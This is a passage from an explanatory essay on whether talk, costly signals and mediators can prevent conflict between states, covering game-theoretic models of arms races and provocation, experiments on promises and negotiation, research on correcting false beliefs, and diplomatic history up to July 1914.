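
| Cost of arming | Say "dove" and arm | Say "hawk" | Say "dove" and refrain if the other says it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **−4.3** | −4.8 | −19.4 |
| 20 | −19.3 | **−19.2** | −20.0 |
| 50 | −49.3 | −48.0 | **−21.2** |

The leader with a cost of 5 mainly wants the other side to refrain, and he says "dove" because most leaders are peaceful, which makes that message more likely to work. The leader with a cost of 50 also says "dove", because arming is so expensive that he would rather risk trusting the other side. The leader with a cost of 20 cares most about matching the other side. He says "hawk" because, although this makes him more likely to face an armed opponent, he always knows what the opponent will do.

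Talk stops the contagion because the middle group has identified itself by saying "hawk". After two "dove" messages, each leader knows that the chance of facing a secret racer is 20 per cent, so refraining means an average loss of 20. Leaders whose cost of arming is slightly above 17 would arm at those odds, and in the game without talk their arming would frighten leaders with higher costs. With talk, those leaders have already said "hawk", so the only leaders left are secret racers, who arm anyway, and leaders with a cost above 21, who prefer to take the risk of refraining.

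This works well only if committed racers are very rare. The table below applies the same equations to different shares of racers. Both sides arm in every row if there is no talk.

| Share of committed racers | Chance that neither side arms, with talk |
|---|---|
| 10% | The messages no longer work |
| 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 94% |

Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem is that the risk of an arms race approaches zero as the share of committed racers does. But the risk can fall slowly, because each committed racer makes lying attractive to others. When one leader in a hundred is a committed racer, 19 in a hundred say "dove" and arm. Peaceful leaders trust someone who says "dove" only while such impostors are scarce, because being caught unarmed is so damaging. The figures depend on how costs are distributed, and a different distribution could make talk more or less effective.

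Even then, peace is only one possible outcome. The leaders might ignore each other's messages, and in another equilibrium talk prevents an arms race only about half the time, however rare committed racers become. Baliga and Sjöström also show that some deception is unavoidable. Unless an arms race is certain, committed racers must sometimes arm against peaceful opponents, because they will never reveal that they are committed to arming.

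Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their three kinds of leader with examples from diplomatic history. They treat the British as sincere doves in 1912, when Churchill, then in charge of the navy, hoped that friendly conversation might avert a naval race with Germany. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he agreed to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. Ronald Reagan was a hawk who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. These examples make the messages easier to imagine, but they don't test the theory, because it is easy to tell a sincere dove from an insincere one in hindsight.

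The model also leaves out two common dangers. If striking first brings a large advantage, many leaders are in effect committed racers, and talk is of little use. Learning about the other side's aims also will not remove a danger that comes from a faulty warning system.

### Talk that provokes

Talking can also make peace less likely. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in country A who knows how much A's leader would lose by attacking, but who can only make a public statement or gesture. Everybody knows he wants A to attack, but the other side still learns something from when he chooses to speak.

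In the earlier case, costs range up to 200 and only about 8 per cent of leaders attack, so both sides keep the peace 84 per cent of the time if nobody talks. The extremist speaks only when the cost to A's leader is between about 18 and 55. A leader in that range would keep the peace if left alone, but would attack if B seemed as likely as not to attack.

When B hears the provocation, it infers that A's leader is one of these nervous moderates and is about to attack. B then attacks too, unless its own cost of attacking is above 100, the loss from being attacked while keeping the peace. Half of all leaders have a cost that high. A's leader expects this response and attacks, so B's inference is right. With or without a provocation, A's leader would attack if his cost were lower and keep the peace if it were higher. In both cases a provocation would only make B more hostile, so the extremist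 stays silent.

When the extremist stays silent, B also infers that A's leader is not a nervous moderate and is therefore more likely to be an aggressor. B's chance of attacking rises slightly, from 8.3 to 9.4 per cent. Overall, the extremist lowers the chance of peace from 84 to 66 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that he leaves every type of leader on both sides worse off, including the most hawkish leaders in his own country.

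The two leaders could agree to ignore him, but Aumann's objection applies, because each would propose this even while planning to attack. A leader who does not respond to a provocation may also look weak at home. One of Baliga and Sjöström's examples is the attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001 by militants they describe as sponsored by Pakistani intelligence. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

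The result changes if leaders back down when they expect an attack. A hawkish extremist then has no influence, but a pacifist does. A peace rally in country A makes B's leader bolder, so A's leader backs down. B is better off, but A's leader would ban the rally if he could.

### Warnings with a price

A statement that requires no sacrifice to make may still have consequences that depend on whether it is true. *The Might of the Pen* (2002), by the American political scientist Anne Sartori, examines one such consequence. If a government is caught bluffing, others are less likely to believe its next warning. It may therefore admit that it will not fight over a minor issue, so that others will believe it when it says it will fight over a major one.

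Suppose a successful bluff wins a concession worth 3, and rivals call half of all bluffs. A government caught bluffing is not believed in the next four disputes, and being believed would have been worth 1 in each. Bluffing then gains an average of 1.5 and loses an average of 2, so the government does better to be honest. But if the concession were worth 5, the average gain would be 2.5, and the government would bluff. Concern for reputation may thus keep governments honest in ordinary disputes but not in the most important ones. It also does little to restrain a government that expects to lose power soon.

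In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Robert Trager pointed to a more immediate risk. A threat may lead the target to arm, look for allies or break off cooperation. Suppose a threat wins the point 40 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of the time it provokes a hostile response that leaves the speaker worse off by 2. The average loss is then 0.6. A government that values the point at 3 gains 1.2 on average, so it makes the threat. One that values it at 1 gains only 0.4, so it keeps quiet. The target can therefore infer that a government that makes the threat cares about the issue.

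Trager agrees with spiral theorists that threats can frighten the other side into hostility. But he argues that if they never did, everybody would make threats and nobody would take them seriously.

### Public and private statements

A leader can also make bluffing riskier by speaking in public. Political scientists say a leader faces *audience costs* if voters or rivals at home will punish the leader for making a threat and then backing down. In 1994 Fearon used this idea to explain why other governments might believe a public threat more readily than a private one.

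But the target of a threat has an audience too. In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), Shuhei Kurizaki argued that a public threat can make it harder for the target to give in. Suppose the target would lose 3 by conceding and 4 by going to war. It would concede to a private threat, but if being seen to give in would lose it another 2, it would fight rather than concede to a public one. Secrecy can therefore be the better choice even if the government making the threat could prove its resolve more easily in public.

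*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, adds messages to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of leaders with short memories. An older leader who thinks he once saw the other side act aggressively can pay to send that side's younger leader a private reassurance. Nobody sends it if it costs too much, and if it costs too little, hostile groups also send it until it means nothing. At costs in between, peaceful leaders sometimes send it after an alarming experience, and hostile groups copy them just often enough to keep the listener in doubt.

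With the payoffs in the safety-testing example, the listener ends up believing that the sender will cooperate with a probability of exactly two thirds, which leaves the listener indifferent between trusting and not trusting. This prevents some conflicts between peaceful groups, but it does not shorten the conflicts that start, because they still end only when one side mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one.

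If messages sometimes leak, the effects can be permanent. A reassurance that becomes public may convince all later leaders that peace is safe if it succeeded, or hopeless if it failed. Either outcome is possible under the same conditions, depending on how later leaders interpret the leak. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges only if audiences can be expected to build on one success, and private channels otherwise. The leaders in their model remember very little, which surely makes a single public event more powerful than it would be for governments with archives.

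### Signals of resolve and signals of goodwill

When words are not enough, a party can turn to costly signals. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways of showing resolve. Leaders can *sink costs*, for example by paying to mobilise troops, and they cannot recover the money whatever happens next. Or they can *tie their hands* by creating audience costs, which they suffer only if they back down.

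Sinking costs may fail as a signal of resolve in the bargaining example. An irresolute B keeps 0.35 instead of 0.1 if A thinks it is resolved, so it would spend up to 0.25 to look that way. A resolved B would spend nothing, because it could get the same 0.35 by fighting. An irresolute B therefore has more reason to send the signal than a resolved B does. This is partly because A makes the final offer. If B could bargain for more than 0.35, showing resolve might be worth the expense.

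Tying hands changes what B will accept. Suppose B's leader stakes so much on keeping at least 0.4 that he would rather fight than take less. A would get 0.5 from war, so it does better to settle for 0.6. But if A's leader has promised his own public at least 0.65, neither can give way, and they may fight over a difference that both would once have been willing to split. Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and that they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands makes war more likely.

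A government that wants to show it is harmless needs a different kind of signal, since mobilising troops would suggest the opposite. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) explains how a trustworthy state can reassure others by making a concession that leaves it open to exploitation. An untrustworthy state will not copy the concession if it would lose more by doing so than it could gain by deceiving the other side.

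In the safety-testing example, a gift of money could not prove goodwill, because a cheat gains more from being trusted (1.5) than a willing party does (1). But giving up bridging equipment, which an army needs to invade but not to defend, might lower the willing party's payoff by 0.3 and the cheat's by 1.8. The willing party would still gain 0.7 overall, while the cheat would lose 0.3, so only the willing party would give it up.

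The concession has to be large enough that a cheat would not make it, but small enough that an honest government would dare to. The right size is hard to find for a government that does not know what a cheat would gain or how much its own officials would object.

### What a mediator can add

Parties that do not believe each other might believe a mediator, and one reason is that a mediator can keep secrets. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can ask each side for its private information and promise to pass on only part of it, depending on what the other side has said.

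Suppose a compromise is worth 1 to each of two sides, A and B. A side that admits it would accept loses 2 if the other is unwilling, because the other will treat the compromise as the starting point for further demands. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is willing, speaking first is worth 0.4 − 1.2, or −0.8, so A keeps quiet. B may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A mediator could ask each side in private and reveal the answers only if both say yes. Saying yes would then be worth 0.4 to A. This depends on both sides answering honestly, and an unwilling side might say yes just to find out whether the other would give way. The mediator therefore needs a way to hold the sides to their answers or to punish false ones.

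A mediator can also help when the parties only disagree about which rule to adopt. Baliga and Sjöström discuss work by Jeffrey Banks and Randall Calvert on a version of the standards game in which each side privately knows how strongly it prefers its own rule. Talking helps the parties coordinate and makes a side more likely to get its rule when it cares a great deal, but the parties may need a mediator to get the best results. In Baliga and Sjöström's own arms race model, talk alone comes close to the best outcome if committed racers are rare. They leave open whether a mediator would help if committed racers were common.

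Some mediators have private information, for instance from their intelligence services. Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) concludes that a mediator may need to be biased for the parties to believe him. Suppose a mediator knows whether B is resolved and cares only about peace. He will always tell A that B is resolved, because if A believed him it would demand 0.65, which B accepts whether or not it is resolved. A knows this, so it ignores him.

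A mediator who wants A to do well would tell A to demand 0.9 if B were irresolute, so A can believe him when he warns that B will fight. His warning cuts the risk of war from 40 per cent to zero. If the mediator is certain about B, even a slight preference for A is enough. If he might be wrong, he has to care more about A's share, or he will advise caution whenever there is any danger of war. A neutral mediator's warning would be worthless here, although most people expect mediators to be neutral. When both sides need convincing, a mediator who favours one may not be enough, because the other has less reason to believe him.

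All of this assumes that a dispute already exists. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, asked what happens if states know beforehand that talks will be available. The danger of war discourages states from arming and starting disputes. If talks reduce that danger, more states may arm so that they can bargain from a stronger position.

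Suppose one state in five arms secretly, and a dispute leads to war half the time if at least one side is armed, but never otherwise. War then follows 18 per cent of disputes. If talks reduced the risk in disputes with an armed side from 50 to 35 per cent and nothing else changed, the overall figure would fall to about 13 per cent. But if the prospect of talks also led two states in five to arm, it would rise to about 22 per cent.

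In the model that Meirowitz and his co-authors study, direct peace talks make peace more likely between states that have already armed to a given level, but they also lead to more arming and eventually more war. In the same model, a form of mediation based on work by the economist Roger Myerson resolves disputes effectively and keeps arming to a minimum. The mediator hears each side in private and recommends a settlement without revealing everything he has heard. He need not always give the larger share to a side that reports being strong, so states gain less by arming or by pretending to have armed. This requires a mediator who can keep secrets and stick to rules announced in advance, even when one more concession to the stronger side would settle the current dispute.

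## What experiments show about talking

In a laboratory, unlike in a war, an experimenter can fix what each player stands to gain, let some pairs talk while others stay silent, and compare what they do. The players are usually students playing for small sums, so the results should be applied to governments with care. But the experiments do show whether people believe unbacked statements more or less readily than the models predict.

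### Promises in assurance games

Aumann had argued that a promise to cooperate in an assurance game gives the listener no information. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all undergraduates. They played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one player chosen at random indicated on a slip which action he or she intended to take. The other read the slip, and then both chose.

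In one version of Charness's game, a player who cooperated got 90 pesetas if the partner also cooperated and 50 if not. A player who chose the safe action got 80 if the partner cooperated and 70 if not. If 70 pesetas counts as 0 and 90 as 1, these are the payoffs of the safety-testing example with *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 1. Charness also ran two riskier versions and a prisoner's dilemma. In some sessions, the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

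| Game | No message | Message, then choice | Choice, then message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assurance, safety-testing payoffs** | 21% | 84% | not tested |
| **Assurance, riskier** | 13% | 88% | 38% |
| **Assurance, riskiest** | 17% | 86% | not tested |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | not tested | 2% | not tested |

Promises made before the sender chose worked far better than Aumann's argument suggests. When the sender had already chosen, results varied widely. Of six groups, two cooperated almost throughout and two soon almost stopped cooperating. On a conservative statistical test, the sessions in which the sender had already chosen did not differ significantly from those without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them kept the promise.

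Other experiments give Aumann more support. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used payoffs with *g* at 0, where Aumann's objection does not apply. According to Charness, both players cooperated in none of the later rounds without messages, in 53 per cent when one player could send a message, and in 90 per cent when both could. Clark, Kay and Sefton then raised *g* above 0. After both players had announced that they would cooperate, people cooperated only half the time, compared with 96 per cent when the same researchers repeated the 1992 game.

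But when Charness used Clark's payoffs and let only one player send messages, both players cooperated 84 per cent of the time. He could not explain why cooperation was so much higher. Two promises at once may be harder to interpret than one, a written slip may be more convincing than a message on a screen, and the students in Barcelona may have trusted each other more.

The effect also depends on both players having something to gain. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's survey of this research, reports that talking did little in an assurance game where only one player benefited from moving to the better outcome.

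In the standards game, talking improves coordination much more when only one player speaks. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, found that silent pairs settled on a common choice 48 per cent of the time. The figure rose to only 55 per cent when both players announced their intentions at once, but to 95 per cent when a single player spoke. The speaker could usually expect to get the rule he or she preferred. Agranov describes a similar result from a game in which one of three people has to do a costly job for the group. When one of them could speak first, he or she usually announced that somebody else would have to do it, and somebody else usually did. The speaker took the whole benefit of the better coordination.

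### Why people keep promises that cost them money

The 2 per cent in Charness's prisoner's dilemma is unusually low for an experiment with communication. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of published experiments and found that self-interest explained people's choices least well when they could talk. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results from prisoner's dilemmas and similar games with more players. Communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who had talked would be more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who had not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. Agranov adds that messages that only state an intended action, like the slips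 in Barcelona, have little or no effect in these games.

Meeting in person might help because people find it harder to cheat someone they have seen, because they can judge whether the other person is honest, or because they dislike breaking a promise. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment with 334 people in Amsterdam, designed to separate these causes. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the other player got nothing.

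| Contact before choosing | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Slightly higher |
| Two minutes of talk, without promises | 43% |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% |

Seeing the partner's face made almost no difference. He and his co-authors attribute about 74 per cent of the total increase to people recognising who would cooperate, and the rest to reluctance to break a promise. The players could predict their partners' choices to some extent, which agrees with Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay's (2016) reanalysis of similar experiments.

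Someone who cared only about money should cheat a partner he recognises as honest, since this brings 12 instead of 8. Recognition can increase cooperation only if many people would give up the extra 4 to avoid exploiting a partner who cooperates. For such people the game is an assurance game, even though the payments alone would not make it one. This supports those who blame misperception for most conflict, but two governments might not feel about each other as these people did.

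How people make a promise also seems to matter. In one trust game that Agranov describes, the first player decides whether to enter a partnership that the second can exploit. First players were somewhat more willing to enter after receiving messages in the second player's own words, but not after receiving a ready-made sentence promising to behave well. Diplomats who repeat an agreed formula may therefore be using one of the least effective kinds of talk.

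### Talking after things go wrong

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one misread action can start a lasting conflict because neither side knows how the other saw it. *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on a related problem with 312 participants in Nottingham. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a seven in eight chance of another round after each one. One time in eight, the computer replaced a player's chosen action with its opposite. The partner saw only the result and could not tell an accident from a betrayal. In half of the sessions, players had to send a message saying which action they had chosen.

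The messages increased cooperation when the rewards for it were higher. When mutual cooperation brought each player 2 and cheating a cooperative partner brought 4, messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent. When mutual cooperation brought only 1 and cheating brought 3, messages lowered first-round cooperation from 39 to 28 per cent, and people lied more often. Arechar and his co-authors tentatively suggest that players in the second case had little reason to believe a partner who called a defection an accident, and that hearing the excuse made them more suspicious.

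In earlier work by some of the same researchers, showing players what their partner had really chosen improved cooperation even where messages did not. This is what one would expect if players doubted their partner's explanations, since the real choice is reliable evidence of intentions and a message is only a claim.

Experiments with players acting as rival firms support the same conclusion. Firms that keep their prices high are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain by undercutting the others. According to Agranov, announcing future prices raises them only slightly and briefly, whereas free conversation lets the players collude and earn more. In one experiment, the players had to keep talking to keep prices high, because prices tended to fall in rounds without communication. When the firms had different costs, the more efficient firm was less interested in talking,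 since the conversation mostly helped its rival.

### Mistaking a shared interest for a conflict

The players in these games could see each other's payments. In most negotiation experiments, each person knows only their own, and part of the task is to find out what the other side wants.

Suppose A and B are negotiating a testing standard. Getting its preferred auditors is worth 4 points to A, and getting its preferred publication date is worth 1. For B, the auditors are worth 1 and the date is worth 4. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 2.5. If A chooses the auditors and B chooses the date, each gets 4. Suppose also that both want the standard to start in January. If each assumes the other wants July, they may agree on April, which neither likes, and consider it a fair compromise.

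In two studies reported in *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), most people started out expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own, an error known as the *fixed-pie assumption*. They learned more about those interests while negotiating, mostly in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. But a substantial number never noticed the issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. A second paper by Thompson and Hastie, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, also found the assumption in what people said when they thought aloud.

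Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments in which two people could settle on an outcome worse for both than another that was easily available. In a later textbook, *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, Thompson estimates that people fail to notice a shared interest in about half of cases and settle on the worse outcome in about a fifth. So people often reach the better outcome without noticing that they want the same thing. Some settle for less even after realising that they agree.

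Much of the loss in these experiments comes from subjective conflict, as judged by the full-information test. But the experimenters built the joint gains into the games, so the experiments show that people overlook such gains but cannot show how large the gains are in a typical dispute between governments. Revealing priorities is also risky. If B learns that A cares mostly about auditors, B can demand larger concessions in return for giving way on them.

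*Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for people who do not trust each other. A negotiator makes offers that cover several issues at once instead of asking about priorities. If B keeps rejecting packages with an early publication date and considering those with a late one, A can infer that B prefers a late date without relying on B's word. B also reveals less by responding to a package than by listing its priorities.

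The error also seems weaker in some settings that resemble diplomacy. *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations* (Kern, Brett and colleagues, 2020) found that people facing several other parties were less likely to assume that all interests were opposed. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that when at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests better and made a larger joint profit. Teams of friends did worse at this than teams whose members were not friends.

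### A good offer from the wrong person

People who understand an offer may still dislike it because of who made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called this *reactive devaluation* and discussed it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In one study from their group, researchers described a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons to people in the United States. Among those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

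In another study, students compared two concessions that Stanford University could make over its investments in apartheid South Africa. It could sell its shares in certain companies at once, or set a deadline for selling more. Of the students who heard that the university was about to adopt the deadline, 85 per cent thought the immediate sale was the larger concession, compared with 40 per cent of those who heard that it was about to adopt the immediate sale.

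Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, used real plans from the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations. Israeli Jews liked their own government's plan less when the researchers said it came from the Palestinians.

Some of this apparent prejudice may be sound reasoning. Suppose an American thinks an arms plan is equally likely to be good or bad for the United States. He expects a Soviet leader to propose 40 per cent of the plans that would be good for the United States and 80 per cent of those that would be bad. Once he hears that Gorbachev has proposed the plan, he should lower his estimate of the chance that it is good from a half to a third. People can likewise expect a university to offer the concession that requires less sacrifice from it. None of these studies cleanly separates such inferences from plain dislike.

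What a mediator should do depends on the cause. If it is dislike, the mediator may only need to put his own name on the plan. In the arms study, naming analysts as the source removed most of the penalty. If the cause is reasonable suspicion, the mediator's name helps only as long as nobody believes the adversary wrote the plan. In that case the parties would do better to examine what the plan would do, perhaps with experts each side chooses for itself.

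### Correcting false beliefs

Some experiments test the claim behind the spiral model by telling people that the other side is less hostile than they think. In *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2020) report seven experiments and a survey with a total of 4,282 participants. People in competing groups consistently overestimated how much the other group would dislike what their own group did. When American partisans learned the true figures, they became less inclined to think that the other party simply wanted to obstruct them. The correction had the most effect on those who had been most wrong. In *The General Fault in Our Fault Lines*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries and found broadly the same pattern.

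In *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) studied a more dangerous belief. In studies with 4,741 participants, Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for violence, or willingness to use it, by 245 to 442 per cent. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34 per cent in one experiment and their willingness to take part in it by 44 per cent in another. Some of the effect on support remained about a month later.

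This resembles an assurance game, in which people will accept violence by their own side if they expect it from the other. It is good evidence that exaggerated fear can raise hostility. But the researchers relied on surveys and did not observe any violence, and hardly any of the participants would have committed it.

Other corrections fade faster. *Why Depolarization Is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled results from 77 treatments meant to reduce dislike between American partisans. The average treatment improved feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect was gone within two weeks. Giving people several treatments, or repeating them, did not help much.

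Warmer feelings are also a poor guide to what people will support. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) compared 25 treatments on 32,059 Americans in a single experiment. The treatments that most reduced dislike of the other party often did not reduce support for undemocratic acts. Correcting false beliefs about the other party was among the most effective ways to reduce that support. These results may give a diplomat who must choose between the two some reason to correct a specific fear rather than become friendlier with a rival.

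All these corrections addressed a false belief that someone with no stake in the quarrel could disprove with a survey. A government usually lacks both advantages. It cannot poll its rival's general staff to find out whether they are planning an attack, and if the rival itself supplies the correction, the government has all the usual reasons to doubt it as cheap talk.

Asking people to imagine the other side's view avoids the need for a trusted source, but it can go wrong. In *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran parallel experiments on the public in China and the United States and found signs of spiral thinking in both. Taking the other side's perspective reduced it less than scholars had hoped, and could backfire when people felt that their country's identity or goals were under threat. Someone who carefully imagines the rival's position may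 conclude that the rival has good reasons to act in threatening ways.

### Meeting the other side

People who have had contact with another group are usually less prejudiced against it. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, combined 515 studies and found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice. This relationship is modest, with contact accounting for less than 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. In many of the studies, people had chosen their own contacts, so their tolerance may have led to the contact as well as resulted from it.

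*The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) covers 27 studies that randomly assigned people to have contact with another group and measured the results at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations, but the effect was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. None of the studies tested the effect on racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, and almost all diplomats are over 25.

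Two field experiments in places with recent violence looked at behaviour as well as attitudes. Salma Mousa (2020) added Muslim players to some football teams of Christians displaced by Islamic State in Iraq and kept other teams all Christian. Christians on mixed teams were more likely to vote for a Muslim opponent to receive a sportsmanship prize, and more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event. They had come to trust the people in the league, but this trust did not extend to strangers.

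Scacco and Warren (2018) taught computer skills in mixed or separate classes to young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of riots. After sixteen weeks, men in the mixed classes were no less prejudiced than those in the separate classes, but they discriminated less in games where they shared out money. Attitudes and behaviour can evidently change separately, so surveys of workshop participants may miss some useful effects and overstate others.

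### From students to states

Officials may think differently from the students in these experiments, though where researchers have tested both, the gap is often smaller than one might expect. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results and found that elites and the public usually responded in similar ways. Druckman and colleagues (2023) found that correcting American state legislators' beliefs about voters of the other party reduced the legislators' support for undemocratic practices, much as it had with ordinary citizens. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) asked members of the Israeli parliament to judge a foreign state's resolve. Public threats and troop mobilisation both made the state look more resolved, as Fearon's theory predicts, but how far they believed such signals depended on their general views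 of foreign policy.

Experience does not necessarily make people more calculating. *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck et al., 2014) reports an experiment with 102 policy and business leaders who had on average 21 years of experience in diplomacy or strategy. They played a game in which one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students did. Bargaining models that assume people will accept any gain may therefore describe diplomats less well than undergraduates.

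A larger difficulty is that states and firms act as groups. Wildschut and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally compete harder against each other than individuals do in mixed-motive games. The difference was larger when the groups could communicate freely, and larger still when the conflict of interest was severe. Balliet and Van Lange (2012) also found that trust predicts cooperation less well between groups than between individuals. Group members can encourage each other to be greedy, and a member who wants to keep a promise may have to defend it to colleagues who took no part in making it.

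This seems to limit the results on promises more than those on finding shared interests, since teams in negotiation experiments did better than individuals at discovering what the other side wanted. It also weakens the most hopeful result from Amsterdam. An envoy may be honest and look honest, but her counterpart needs to predict what her government will do, and he can learn little about that from two minutes with her. If she makes a promise, the decision whether to keep it may later fall to a successor who feels no guilt about breaking it.

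The effect of high stakes is harder to study, because experimenters cannot offer students anything as valuable as a province. In *Split or Steal?*, Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied a British television show in which two contestants talked and then each secretly chose whether to share or steal a jackpot averaging over $20,000. About 53 per cent chose to share, so large sums do not eliminate cooperation. But contestants were no more likely to share with somebody who could be expected to share, which is the opposite of what He et al. found in Amsterdam. The contestants also knew that viewers would think badly of them for stealing. A government that secretly breaks an agreement may have no such audience, and some of its own public may approve if they find out.

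The results from assurance games are probably the safest to apply to negotiations between governments, because a party in these games can keep its word out of self-interest, and a group can recognize its interests as well as an individual can. But Charness told all his players the true payoffs, and they knew that their partners had the same ones, whereas two governments discussing a treaty have to work out which game they are in while they talk.

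## What diplomatic history and conflict data show

Historians frequently disagree about which conflicts rested on mistakes and which on interests, even though they can often read both governments' private papers, which the governments themselves could not do. They disagree because frightened states and states with incompatible aims leave similar evidence. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, gives the example of the United States and Japan, which answered each other's moves with harsher ones throughout the 1930s and up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Both governments misjudged each other, but the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to letting Japan have it.

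Historians of the Seven Years' War have had a similar argument. Patrice Higonnet thought nobody wanted the war, and that Britain and France turned a trivial quarrel into a large one by countering each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America was at stake from the start, and that the fighting began on a small scale only because each side thought the other would give way. Both accounts fit the sequence of events.

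A dispute can also escalate without any misperception, because a government has more to lose by retreating once it has staked money and prestige. In 1953 American intelligence officials considered how China and the Soviet Union would respond to heavier attacks in Korea. They thought the communists would probably accept an armistice if, before the attacks began, they faced a clear choice between concessions and a much wider war. But the United States could hardly make that choice clear without attacking, and an attack would make it harder for the communists to concede.

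The fact that talks often come before peace is also misleading because governments are more likely to negotiate when they are already close to a deal. Suppose that 50 of 100 disputes are nearly settled, and that nine in ten of these end peacefully, compared with one in ten of the others, whether or not governments talk. If governments hold talks in 40 of the nearly settled disputes and 10 of the others, 74 per cent of the disputes with talks will end peacefully, compared with 26 per cent of those without. Talks will seem to have almost tripled the chance of peace, although they had no effect.

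### Three tests

One way to test whether fear was driving a government is to check whether its behaviour changed once it had verified information about its rival. A state that armed only because it feared an attack should relax when it has proof that nobody is planning one. This *verification test* is hard to apply because states rarely get such proof. Jervis cites the historian Robert Seton-Watson, who thought that even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the tsar had known the British were reading his telegrams, he could have used them to deceive.

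The *concession test* is whether the other side returned a small concession. A party with assurance payoffs would return it, and one with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs would not. However, an aggressor may return a small favour to get a larger one, and a frightened state may not notice the concession at all. Jervis points out that threats are dramatic and concessions often are not. American leaders drew few conclusions when the Soviet Union agreed to the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, under which it withdrew its troops from Austria.

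The *full-information test* is whether the parties would still have disagreed if both had known the truth. Historians have to infer the answer from what the parties said they wanted and what they gave up to get it. They also have to decide which facts the test assumes the parties know. For 1914, it matters a great deal whether those facts include only the enemy's aims or also how the war would turn out.

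### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to support Austria. On 23 July, Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. German leaders hoped that Britain would stay neutral, and some hoped that France and even Russia would stay out. According to Jervis, all the participants thought the war would be short.

Serbia accepted most of the ultimatum on 25 July. When the Kaiser read the reply three days later, he thought it removed every reason for war, but Austria declared war on Serbia that same day. By the concession test, this part of the conflict was largely objective, because Austria wanted to end Serbia's power to threaten it, and Serbia's conciliatory reply did not do that.

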